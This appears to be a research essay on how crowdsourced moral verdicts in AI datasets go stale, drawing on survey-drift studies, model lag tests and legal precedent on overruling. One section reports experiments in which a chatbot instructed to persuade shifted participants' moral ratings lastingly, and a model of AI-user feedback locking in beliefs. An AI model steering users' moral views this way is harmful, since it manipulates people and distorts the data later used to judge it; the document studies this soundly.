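It is hard to know which of these changes an AI system should follow. People who come to rely on a single feature may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired and taking a shortcut. People who were unstable on both measures may have judged each case afresh or answered partly at random. They answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which suggests less deliberation. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from choices alone why a preference changed, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

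The instability made people harder to predict. One type of neural network, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 did worse than the models trained on individuals in all four groups.

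The researchers also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the models made more errors as time since training increased in three of four tests, and in the fourth the increase just missed statistical significance. This is better evidence of real change than the high error rate. Constant random noise would make a person equally hard to predict a day later and a week later, so it can't explain the increase. Growing fatigue could explain it, however. The study also lasted less than two weeks, so it provides little evidence about norms that shift over years.

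### Correcting for noise

If researchers know how often noise alone flips a yes-or-no verdict, they can estimate how many verdicts have really changed. Suppose the same people answer the same question twice, years apart. Let *d* be the share whose two answers differ, *n* the share whose answers would differ through noise alone, and *c* the share whose underlying verdict has changed.

Among the 1 − *c* whose verdict hasn't changed, noise makes a share *n* look as if it had. Among the *c* whose verdict has changed, noise hides the change in a share *n* by turning the new answer back into the old one. The observed flip rate is therefore

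*d* = (1 − *c*)*n* + *c*(1 − *n*) = *n* + *c*(1 − 2*n*)

which rearranges to

*c* = (*d* − *n*) / (1 − 2*n*)

If 14% of answers differ and noise alone would make 10% differ, the share of people who really changed their verdict is 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. In a group of 1,000, that is 50 people, 45 of whom would show the change. Noise would make another 95 of the remaining 950 appear to have changed, so about two-thirds of the 140 observed flips would be false.

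The same arithmetic works for labels in a dataset. Here *d* is the share of labels that differ between the old panels and new ones, and *n* is the share that differ between two new panels of the original size, both questioned now. This *n* includes chance differences in who is on a panel as well as raters' own inconsistency. With one rater per item, *n* can easily reach 38%, and each percentage point of error in *d* then shifts the estimate by about four points. At 50%, the formula gives no estimate because the labels are no better than coin tosses.

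The formula also requires noise to affect changed and unchanged verdicts equally. This is doubtful because close verdicts are noisier and easier to flip. Suppose half the cases are clear, with no noise and no change, and the other half have 20% noise and 10% real change. The true overall change is 5%. The observed flip rate would be 13% and the average noise 10%, so the formula would give 3.75%. Applying it separately to clear and close cases avoids this error.

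Noise must also have been about the same in both rounds. Old datasets rarely include a retest, so maintainers have to measure noise now and assume that the original raters were equally careful. If the retest comes too soon, people repeat what they remember saying, which makes *n* too low and the estimate of change too high. If it comes too late, *n* includes some real change. An interval of a week or two seems a reasonable compromise for everyday norms.

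Sampling error may be the biggest practical problem. If *d* and *n* in the example each came from 300 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for real change would run from about −1% to 11%, which includes zero. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side of the estimate would take nearly 3,000 answers for each figure.

Finally, *c* includes people who switched in either direction. If 50 people in 1,000 turned against an act and 50 others came to accept it, 10% would have changed their answer, but the share who condemn the act would be the same. For a dataset, the drift that matters is a change in that share. Balanced noise doesn't create such a change on average, but it makes a real one look smaller. At 10% noise, each answer is wrong about 5% of the time, and a true shift of ten points would look like about nine. For items with many raters, comparing shares is therefore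 simpler and safer than counting flipped labels.

### What existing datasets show

There is little direct evidence of drift in crowdsourced verdicts. Civil Comments is one of the few datasets with labels from several dates. It contains comments from news websites that raters have marked for toxicity, meaning roughly whether a comment is rude or hateful enough to drive people away. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from 2017, 2022 and 2023.

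The researchers used a measure that divides the agreement between two groups by the agreement within them. A score of 1 means members of one group agree with members of the other as much as they agree among themselves. The 2017 raters scored 0.65 against the general group of 2022 raters. Groups questioned in 2022 scored at least 0.80 against one another, even though one was drawn from African American raters and another from LGBTQ raters.

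The 2023 labels don't fit the apparent drift. That year's two pools of raters, both experienced in this kind of work, scored 0.73 and 0.85 against the 2017 raters but only 0.19 and 0.42 against the general group of 2022. If norms had moved steadily in one direction, the 2023 labels should have been closer to those of 2022. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the raters' backgrounds mattered more than the date.

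Even that is uncertain, because several things changed at once. The 2023 labels came from only ten people and covered 50 comments chosen to include different levels of disagreement. The researchers also added a question about whether a comment would make the rater leave the discussion, and asked for a written explanation. Agreement scores also can't show whether people had become stricter or more lenient. The comparison does show that noise can differ between rounds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 2017 raters agreed with one another at 0.14 and the general group of 2022 at 0.24.

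Reddit has far more verdicts, but the disputes differ from year to year, so the fall in "not the asshole" verdicts that Nguyen and colleagues recorded between 2018 and 2019 isn't clear evidence of drift. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) reports that 57% of 1.26 million verdicts from January 2017 to August 2019 were "not the asshole". That figure can't confirm or contradict the fall, because the study pooled the years, counted individual comments instead of the forum's official verdicts, and left out posts with fewer than 50 comments.

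Knowing who gave each verdict would help a little. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) uses 126,716 Reddit verdicts from 2018 to 2022 for which the commenter's age and gender are known. A researcher could use such data to check whether verdicts changed within one group, such as women in their twenties. But the verdicts cover 36,163 posts, about 3.5 per post, and the disputes being judged would still differ from year to year.

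Reddit users also don't vote independently. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes how they can see and upvote one another's judgments before the forum settles on a verdict. One persuasive early comment could therefore decide a close case, and the same crowd might reach a different verdict if the thread were rerun.

The new verdicts that Chen and colleagues collected on old Reddit dilemmas come closer to a proper repeat. However, they deliberately chose many controversial cases. In 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the minority side had 30 to 50% of the Reddit verdicts. With about 32 new verdicts per dilemma, the standard error on an evenly split case is around nine percentage points, so only a very large change in a single dilemma would stand out. An average over all the dilemmas would be more precise, but the change of respondents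 would still affect it.

The 400 Social Chemistry rules with 50 annotators each would be a better place to start. A maintainer could have two new panels, both similar to the old annotators, judge these rules under the original instructions. The difference between the old and new answers would be the apparent change, and the difference between the two new panels would show how much noise to expect. A third panel drawn from today's adult population could show the effect of new generations.

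Two panels of 50 would produce 40,000 answers. These would cost about £1,900 before platform fees, at 20 seconds an answer and the £8.36 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Checking ETHICS might cost even less, because its creators left out divisive subjects. If its clear cases are as stable as the easy kidney choices, noise would flip only one or two percent of the answers, so even a few reversed verdicts would be worth investigating.

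## What language models do with old verdicts

A language model learns from text and labels from many dates, and its answers don't show which dates they reflect. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a study of whether models can estimate what ordinary people would consider reasonable in a legal dispute, warns of a "democratic lag", in which a model reflects the views of past majorities instead of present ones. It proposes labelling each model with the date its training data ends, so that users can allow for later changes. Tests of current models suggest that this date would be at best a rough guide, because a model can be up to date about one country and years behind on another.

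### Forty countries and four models

The most detailed test is *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026). It compares four models with the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. The comparison covers four rounds of the survey, called waves, with fieldwork from about 1999 to 2023, and 40 countries that took part in at least three of those waves.

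A typical prompt asked a model to estimate how many adults living in Argentina in 2017 would choose each point on a scale from 1 (homosexuality is never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Other questions covered abortion, religion, national pride and the qualities children should learn at home. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the estimates.

They then reduced the answers to two scores for each country. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and participation. The two scores place each country on a map, and a model's error is the distance between its position and the survey's.

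When the prompt named a country but no year, the average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 units, depending on the model. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so the models distinguished between countries fairly well. To estimate how dated the models' answers were, Daryani and colleagues found the wave closest to each answer and counted the years from that wave to the country's latest one. They left out four countries whose values had hardly changed.

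| Model | Average lag (years) | Median lag (years) | Countries where the latest wave fits best | Share of real change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 36% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 0 | 58% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 0 | 56% | 0.56 |

The average lags probably overstate how dated the models' answers are. A lag can't be negative, so any error that brings an answer closer to an older survey wave raises the average, and errors in the other direction can't offset it. An inaccurate model would therefore appear to lag even if it had no bias towards older values. Qwen was the least accurate of the four models, and its errors leaned towards secular and self-expression values, the direction in which most of the countries had been moving. Its answers were ahead of the surveys on average, but its measured lag was still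 4.7 years.

The lag is also measured against the latest survey, which in the United States took place in 2017. If opinion has kept moving in the same direction since then, a model that matches an older wave lags by more than the measured amount, but if opinion has reversed, an up-to-date model could appear to lag.

The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which the prompts named the year of each survey. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced about half to two-thirds of the movement. They exaggerated change in the four most stable countries, where the median movement was 0.097 units in the surveys and 0.113 to 0.170 in the models' estimates. The models may partly be applying a general trend to every country. The researchers tested this by shuffling the order of each model's changes from one period to the next. Gemini and Claude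 matched the surveys better with the changes in their original order, which suggests they had learned something about when countries changed, but the order made no difference for Qwen.

Reversals were harder for the models to reproduce. Values in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe moved one way and then turned back. Testing four models on these six countries gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal, and the models succeeded in four. The researchers counted a success if the model's path turned sharply at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance. For Zimbabwe, Claude's path turned at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. Six countries are too few to show which kinds of reversal models miss, but someone who relied on a model to detect a reversal would often miss it.

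Adding the year of the latest survey to a prompt that already named the country changed the average error by less than 0.01 units. This is a fairly weak test, since a prompt without a year already implies the recent past. Naming different years did change where the models placed countries, so dates do affect their answers. But the result suggests that adding the current year to a prompt won't correct an outdated answer.

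These results concern national values, many of them contested, and may not hold for everyday manners. The models were also estimating how other people would answer. A model could describe Argentine opinion accurately and still apply a different standard when a user in Argentina asks whether it was rude to refuse a meal.

### Why the newest survey can still fit best

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. Using 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three waves of the same survey, they scored how closely the models' spread of answers matched each country's. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because people living today give the feedback that shapes models and because recent opinions are easier to find online.

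Their choice of countries favoured this result. They included a country only if a model matched its answers about as well as the average of all human answers did, and they used the latest wave to check this. A country could therefore qualify partly because its latest answers happened to be close to the model's, and its earlier answers would not have that advantage.

Still, the selection can't be the whole explanation, because the newer study found the same pattern on average. These are the mean distances between each model's answer and the surveys, for the 36 countries whose values had changed:

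| Survey | Gemini | Claude | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest wave | 0.155 | 0.180 | 0.194 | 0.230 |
| One wave earlier | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.270 |
| Two waves earlier | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.257 | 0.316 |

All four models fit the latest survey wave best on average, although two of them fit an older wave better in most individual countries. A model can lag in some countries and still fit the latest wave best on average. Suppose a model is 0.10 units from the latest wave and 0.30 from the previous one in two countries, but 0.20 from the latest and 0.15 from the previous one in a third. Its average distance is 0.13 from the latest wave and 0.25 from the previous one, so it looks up to date despite lagging in the third country. If the waves were seven years apart, its average lag would be 2.3 years.

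For Claude, the two latest waves are nearly tied, at 0.180 and 0.184. The gap is so small that minor errors could determine which wave is closest in many countries, which is another reason not to take the seven-year lag literally.

The same problem could arise with a collection of moral verdicts. A model might agree with current opinion on average but still repeat an outdated verdict on tipping or ghosting. Finding those cases would require scoring each verdict separately, using enough new answers that the result isn't just noise.

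### Fixed tests and moving language

Using old verdicts as a test's answer key can also give a misleading picture of which models are best. The closest evidence comes from hate speech, where vocabulary and people's sense of what is offensive can change quickly. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings of 20 models on four standard hate speech tests with their rankings on two tests designed to reflect changes in language.

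The first of these used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. One change Di Bonaventura and colleagues had in mind was that "gammon", a British word for ham, became a political insult. The second used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence had a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", and the other had an older expression with the same meaning. A model should therefore have given both sentences in a pair the same verdict. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%.

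Models that ranked high on the standard tests didn't reliably rank high on the new ones. Seven of the eight correlations between the rankings were negative, ranging from −0.07 to −0.31, and the eighth was 0.19. However, all eight 90% confidence intervals included zero, so the data don't show that good scores on old tests predict bad performance on new language. Even the standard tests correlated only modestly with one another, at 0.36 on average. The Reddit posts also came from a dataset about Singapore, so location could explain some of the mismatch.

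Most models became worse at identifying hateful posts between 2017 and 2022 and better at identifying harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts, which combines the share of hateful posts it catches with the share of posts it labels hateful that really are, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the general pattern to models relying on older word associations, but the results by year need careful interpretation because the mix of posts also changed. FLAN-T5-small never correctly identified a hateful post, yet its F1 score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it called every post harmless, those scores imply that the share of harmless posts rose from about 50% to 71%.

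F1 for hateful posts falls as such posts become rarer, even if the model is just as good as before. A model that always catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones would score 0.76 when half the posts are hateful and about 0.63 when 29% are. The falling share of hateful posts could therefore account for most of GPT-4o's decline.

An older study gives another reason not to treat falling accuracy as a sign of changing norms. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) trained hate speech classifiers on tweets from before 4 March 2015 and tested them on tweets from the next eleven days. On average, these classifiers were about 4.5 points less accurate than ones also trained on test-period tweets. Moral standards can hardly have changed in eleven days, but many of the tweets concerned particular events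 and celebrities, and the share of hateful tweets also changed. When that share was evened out, the average relative gain from training on test-period tweets fell from 5.2% to 3.1%.

All the underlying models had been trained on general text from well after 2015, but their performance still dropped. In the same study, classifiers that sorted tweets by topic or sentiment lost little or no accuracy over time. A maintainer who sees a model do worse on recent cases should therefore first check what the cases are about and how many fall into each category. No one rejudged the old posts in these tests, so they provide evidence about changing language and subject matter but little about stale verdicts.

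### The feedback loop

So far, opinion has moved independently of the models, but models might also affect opinion, which could make an old verdict last longer. A model could repeat the verdict, and some users could adopt it. Researchers would then collect new labels from those users, or from people like them, and train the next model on answers the previous one helped shape.

Deference to models would distort close verdicts most. Suppose 55% of people now accept an act that a model still labels rude. If one in ten of those people defer to the model, acceptance falls to 49.5%. A new survey would then return the old majority verdict, and the dataset's maintainers would conclude that it had never gone out of date.

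No study here follows a moral verdict all the way round this loop. There is evidence for parts of it, of uneven quality.

The loop's first step assumes that models repeat old verdicts, which is only partly true. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that models often disagree with one another about everyday dilemmas, so they can't all be repeating the verdicts of a single community. It also suggests that safety training encourages models to validate users and hedge, which would weaken an old verdict. The loop also wouldn't necessarily favour older attitudes. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries, on average, closer to the self-expression end of the scale than the latest surveys did, so these models might nudge their users ahead of public opinion.

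### Whether users absorb a chatbot's verdicts

An experiment on moral judgment addresses the second step. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each person rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

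After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four situations, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to change the participant's judgment. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each situation again right afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

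| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and didn't return to their old level within two weeks. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, though Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over that time. Effects on how much punishment people recommended were small and inconsistent. Neither group's average rating crossed the middle of the scale, so most yes-or-no labels based on these ratings would probably have stayed the same.

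The design could make the effect look larger than it was because of regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, since their ratings averaged between 5 and 6 and shifts in any high and low ratings could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. If some regression remained, it would probably be larger after two weeks, when people had forgotten their first answers, which would fit the pattern in the table.

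The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a situation for five minutes, because participants in the neutral conversations talked about something else. Researchers had also told this chatbot to persuade, so an assistant that mentions an outdated verdict in passing might have much less influence, or it might have more in total because people consult it every day. The experiment still makes it plausible that talking with a chatbot can affect the answers people later give to researchers.

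### From users back to the model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied the whole loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

In the mathematical model, one AI system and a group of users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving new but noisy evidence. Users tell the AI system what they believe, it combines their beliefs, and they use the result to update their own. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier opinions. So they count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence to the system, and then count it again.

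Let *N* be the number of participants, including the AI system. Let *λ*<sub>1</sub> be the weight it gives to each user's belief and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight each user gives to its belief, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group ends up confident in a false answer if

(*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows or shrinks on each trip from the users to the AI system and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so recycled confidence quadruples on every trip. It soon overwhelms the new evidence, which accumulates only steadily, and chance variations in the early evidence determine the result. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so recycled confidence fades and the group finds the right answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual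 tends to fall as a group grows, so even millions of users may not meet the condition.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the truth is fixed and everyone can observe it, whereas a social norm depends partly on what people think and can change. A loop strong enough to outweigh new evidence would presumably also outweigh signs that a norm had changed, but this is an inference from the model, which didn't include a truth that changes.

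In the simulation, a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Another copy of the model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. In all four topics, opinions that had been spread out or divided gathered near one end of the scale. Those on the Ginsburg question had done so after 200 rounds.

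The setup made agreement likely, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and nobody received new evidence from outside. The authority read the opinions in its prompt and was not retrained. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce lock-in among copies of a language model, but experiments with people would be needed to find out how far they behave the same way.

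The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They expected variety to fall over time, and faster after the site switched to a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data.

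The first prediction had mixed success. In conversations about values, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second did better, as the trend turned downwards at all three switches with data. Among the most active 1% of users, after allowing for differences between individuals and changes over time, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but the result was statistically significant on only two.

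This is weak evidence for a loop. People may use a new version for different tasks, and they can ask about fewer subjects without adopting the model's opinions. The records don't show what users believed before or after a conversation. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

A better test would assign people at random to different chatbots. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, which would let researchers outside the AI companies run the experiment. In a study of stale verdicts, one group could receive answers based on verdicts from 2020, a second could receive answers based on a fresh survey, and a third could use no chatbot. If the first group's own judgments were still closer to the old verdicts than the other groups' were months later, that would establish the second step under fairly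 realistic conditions. Researchers could then train a model on each group's judgments to see whether the difference carried over to the next generation of models.

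## Overruling an outdated verdict

Suppose a repeat survey shows that most people no longer accept a stored verdict. The dataset's maintainer could delete it, add a new verdict beside it, or declare that the old one no longer counts. Courts face a similar choice. They usually follow a precedent even when the present judges would have decided the case differently. Most of their tests for when to depart from a precedent also make sense for moral verdicts. But the tests carry different weight there, because a court settles what the law is, while most verdict collections only record what people think.

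### Why courts keep decisions they doubt

*Precedent in a Polarized Era* (Price, 2018), a review of a book by the legal scholar Randy Kozel, lists the main reasons for and against following precedent. Following earlier decisions saves judges from arguing the same question again, draws on the experience of many judges, and gives similar cases similar results. It also limits the influence of any one judge and protects people who have planned around a ruling. However, it makes mistakes and injustices last longer.

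Sometimes a rule's certainty matters more than its content. Litigation Letter's *Overturning own decision* cites a 1774 judgment that made this point about trade, where merchants need to know the rules before they make a deal. According to Hoyer (2026), the US Supreme Court has at times described its respect for precedent as a policy of preferring settled rules to correct ones. A few moral verdicts are similar. For example, it hardly matters whether the host or the guest pays for dinner, as long as both expect the same thing. But most verdicts are useful only if they match what people think, so a repository has less reason than a court to keep a verdict for the sake of stability.

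To keep the law certain, the House of Lords, Britain's highest court until 2009, refused from the late 19th century to depart from its own decisions. In July 1966 Gardiner (1966), the Lord Chancellor, announced a change in what lawyers call the Practice Statement. The judges would still treat earlier decisions as "normally binding" but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. *Legal Precedent Rule Relaxed*, a press report of the time, gave a decision influenced by outdated conditions as an example of one the judges might depart from.

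The wording sets almost no limit, but Rose (2022) points out that the judges have applied it narrowly. Reed (2023) explains in *Departing from Precedent* that if a majority could overturn a reasonable decision just because it preferred another reasonable answer, a different majority could restore the first answer in a third case, and nothing would be settled. The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords, therefore doesn't overrule a decision merely because today's judges would decide it differently. It has twelve judges and usually sits in panels of five, but it uses a larger panel when asked to overrule a decision, partly because a different five might have reached a different result.

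Small panels of raters have the same problem, only worse, because two panels will often disagree on a close case even if nobody has changed their mind. If each new panel's verdict replaced the last, verdicts on close cases would keep flipping, so a decision to overrule should rest on far more answers than most stored verdicts did.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court overruled a 1985 House of Lords decision that had left it to doctors to judge how much to tell patients about risks. The patient had diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely, and her doctor hadn't warned her that this could cause complications in a normal delivery. As Reed recounts, the court held that the doctor should have told her, because society had changed and patients now expect to take part in decisions about their treatment. This is probably the closest legal parallel to overruling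 a stale moral verdict.

### The American factors

American judges work from a list of factors. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), which had allowed public employers to make non-members pay a fee to the union that represented them. The Court considered five factors:

| Factor | The Court's finding about *Abood* |
|---|---|
| Quality of reasoning | It leaned on two earlier cases that had not settled the free speech question |
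| Workability | Judges could not draw a clear line between spending that non-members had to help pay for and spending they did not |
| Consistency with related decisions | In other cases, the Court had generally not let governments make their employees support a political party |
| Later developments | Public-sector unions and public spending had grown, and unions had proved able to represent workers without the fees |
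| Reliance | Unions had negotiated contracts with the fees in mind, but the contracts were short and the Court had been criticising *Abood* since 2012 |

The U.S. Supreme Court used a similar list in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) to overrule *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which had protected a right to abortion. The majority added the nature of the error to the list and called *Roe* "egregiously wrong from the start". It also took a narrower view of reliance than *Casey*, which had given weight to people's general expectation that abortion would remain available. The majority looked for more concrete plans, like those people make around property or contracts.

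Critics doubt that such lists constrain anyone. Price suspects that judges first decide how wrong a precedent is and then arrange the other factors to fit. *Precedent and Discretion* (Baude, 2020) objects instead that the U.S. Supreme Court has no consistent way of choosing which precedents to reconsider. In *Janus*, for example, the Court overruled one half of *Abood* and never seriously questioned the half that Baude thinks was actually wrong. The dispute continues over *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the majority overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal by the president. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* reports that the majority went through the usual factors, but *A President Unbound* objects that it gave precedent little weight, if any.

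Baude's complaint applies to verdict collections too. A maintainer who rechecks only the verdicts that look old-fashioned could have good grounds for every overruling and still bias the collection, because stale verdicts that suit the maintainer's views would stay in place.

### The factors applied to a stored verdict

Take an invented verdict from 2020, "It's rude to use your phone at a restaurant table."

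A maintainer could judge whether the verdict is workable by checking whether people agree on what it covers. If raters who accept it still disagree about whether it covers paying by phone, showing someone a photograph or looking up a word, the verdict is too vague to guide a system, whether or not it is out of date. Splitting it into more specific cases would help more than reversing it.

Checking consistency means comparing the verdict with verdicts on similar cases. If the repository accepts glancing at a watch and reading a menu on a phone, a flat ban on phones stands out much as *Abood* did among free speech cases. This check works only if the similar verdicts are newer or better supported than the verdict in question. Nearly all the verdicts in the Commonsense Norm Bank date from the same seven months, so they could agree with each other even if they were all stale.

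Later developments are one of several factors for a court, but they are nearly the only factor that matters for a collection that claims to record public opinion. If a careful repeat survey finds that most people have changed their minds, the old verdict is wrong about current opinion, even if the other factors favor keeping it. A change in circumstances also counts. For example, if restaurants replace printed menus with codes that diners scan, people may accept phones at the table without having changed their views about paying attention to their companions.

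The legal test of how well a decision was reasoned is hard to apply to crowdsourced verdicts, because they usually record no reasons. Reddit users often explain themselves in comments, but a tally of votes leaves the explanations out. The nearest substitute is the quality of the procedure. A maintainer can check how many people gave the verdict, who they were and what instructions they had. A verdict from a single annotator deserves less protection than one from 50.

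Losing this factor may not matter much. Law & Liberty's *How Janus Weakens Stare Decisis* argues that once judges declare a precedent badly reasoned, they are clearly going to overrule it. It contrasts *Janus*, which began with the quality of *Abood*'s reasoning, with *Casey*, in which the judges upheld *Roe* without reviewing its reasoning in depth. As Price describes it, Kozel proposes that judges who disagree deeply about the constitution should rely mostly on factors they can apply in the same way whatever their views. Similarly, people who disagree about morality may never agree on whether a verdict was well reasoned, but they could agree on whether the public still holds it.

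### Who relies on an answer

Reliance is harder to apply to datasets, partly because lawyers haven't settled what it means. *In Search of Lost Reliance* (2026) finds that the US Supreme Court often applies the idea without clear standards. In practice, assessing reliance on a stored verdict means asking who would lose something if the verdict changed.

Most users would lose very little if an outdated verdict were overruled. Someone who asked a chatbot last year whether to put their phone away at dinner would be unaffected, because the dinner is over. Reliance is stronger when several people have organised something around an answer, such as a restaurant that has printed a phone policy on its menus, though the owner could still reprint them.

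Developers and researchers have more at stake. A company that trained its model on the old verdict would have to retrain it or run a model that contradicts the repository. Researchers who used the verdict in a test could no longer compare new scores with old ones. But these problems are mostly transitional, and the reasoning in *Janus* suggests how to limit them. The Court gave the unions' reliance little weight because they had known for years that the rule was in doubt and because their contracts would soon expire. A maintainer could give similar notice by announcing which verdicts are under review and making changes only in scheduled releases.

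Reliance on a precedent is not always a good reason to keep it. According to Faegre Drinker, the majority in *Slaughter* held that Congress had no legitimate reliance interest in the old decision, even though Congress had supposedly relied on it when creating agencies. Likewise, a developer who has tuned a model to do well on a test has no good claim to keep a wrong answer in the answer key.

Reed says that judges tend to reconsider a recent precedent more readily than an old one, because more people are likely to have relied on the old one. But people usually rely little on a moral verdict in a dataset, and the older the verdict is, the more time opinion has had to change. A maintainer should therefore be more willing to reconsider an old verdict than a recent one.

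### Distinguishing instead of overruling

A judge who distinguishes a precedent leaves it in force but finds that it doesn't cover the new case. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this. The new case may lack something that supported the old outcome, or contain something extra that counts against that outcome. A surgeon on call who checks a phone at dinner has an excuse that the ordinary diner lacked, so the verdict on the ordinary diner can stand. Distinguishing is the right approach when circumstances have changed but attitudes haven't, as with shaking hands during the pandemic.

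Distinguishing cases can also become a way to avoid overruling. Before 1966, Reed explains, the House of Lords avoided precedents it disliked by drawing strained distinctions between cases, which made the law less certain. A maintainer could do the same by adding exceptions for quick glances, shared photographs and messages from the babysitter until the ban on phones covered almost nothing. The entry would still contain the word "rude", and a system that retrieved it without its exceptions would give a bad answer. A simple test is to give new raters the original case with no facts changed. If they reject the old verdict, adding exceptions will not fix it.

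Which new cases a verdict covers also depends on whether anyone recorded a reason for it. Liu, Lorini and colleagues compare two models by the philosopher John Horty. Suppose raters judge that someone who types a quick reply while a companion is speaking has been rude. Horty's *result model* needs no reasons. It takes the verdict to show only that the companion's speaking and the typing together outweigh the quickness of the reply, so the verdict doesn't cover someone who merely reads a message. In the *reason model*, the judge also states which factors were enough. If the raters had said that only ignoring the speaker mattered, the verdict would cover reading as well. Verdicts without reasons therefore settle fewer new cases, and a system that applies them more widely is guessing the raters' reasons.

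### Overruling for the future only

When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule normally applies to past events, including those in the case before it. The doctor in *Montgomery* had acted while the 1985 decision was still in force, but the judges held her to the standard they announced in 2015. Under prospective overruling, a court applies the new rule only to later events. This protects people who followed the old rule, which is the concern behind the Practice Statement's warning about contracts. However, the person who persuaded the court to change the rule may not benefit from the change, and prospective overruling looks more like legislating than judging.

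These objections hardly matter for an outdated moral verdict. If most people thought it was rude to check a phone at dinner in 2020 but most accept it in 2026, each verdict is correct for its time. Someone going out tonight needs the new verdict, but would need the old one to judge whether they offended a friend at a dinner in 2020. Scores from tests run before the change can also stay as they are, because the answer key was right at the time.

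A verdict that was wrong from the start needs different treatment. If the only annotator misread the description, or if the majority reflected only who happened to be online, the verdict never matched public opinion, and the correction should apply to every date. This is roughly the difference between *Montgomery*, in which expectations had changed, and *Dobbs*, in which the majority said that *Roe* had always been wrong. If a maintainer records both kinds of change as an "update", nobody can later work out how much of the change was drift.

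### A formal model of overruling

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) defines overruling precisely enough for a computer to apply. Its purpose is to provide a way to check whether programs that predict court decisions respect precedent. Earlier models, including Horty's, assumed that the stored cases never contradict one another, but in real collections they may.

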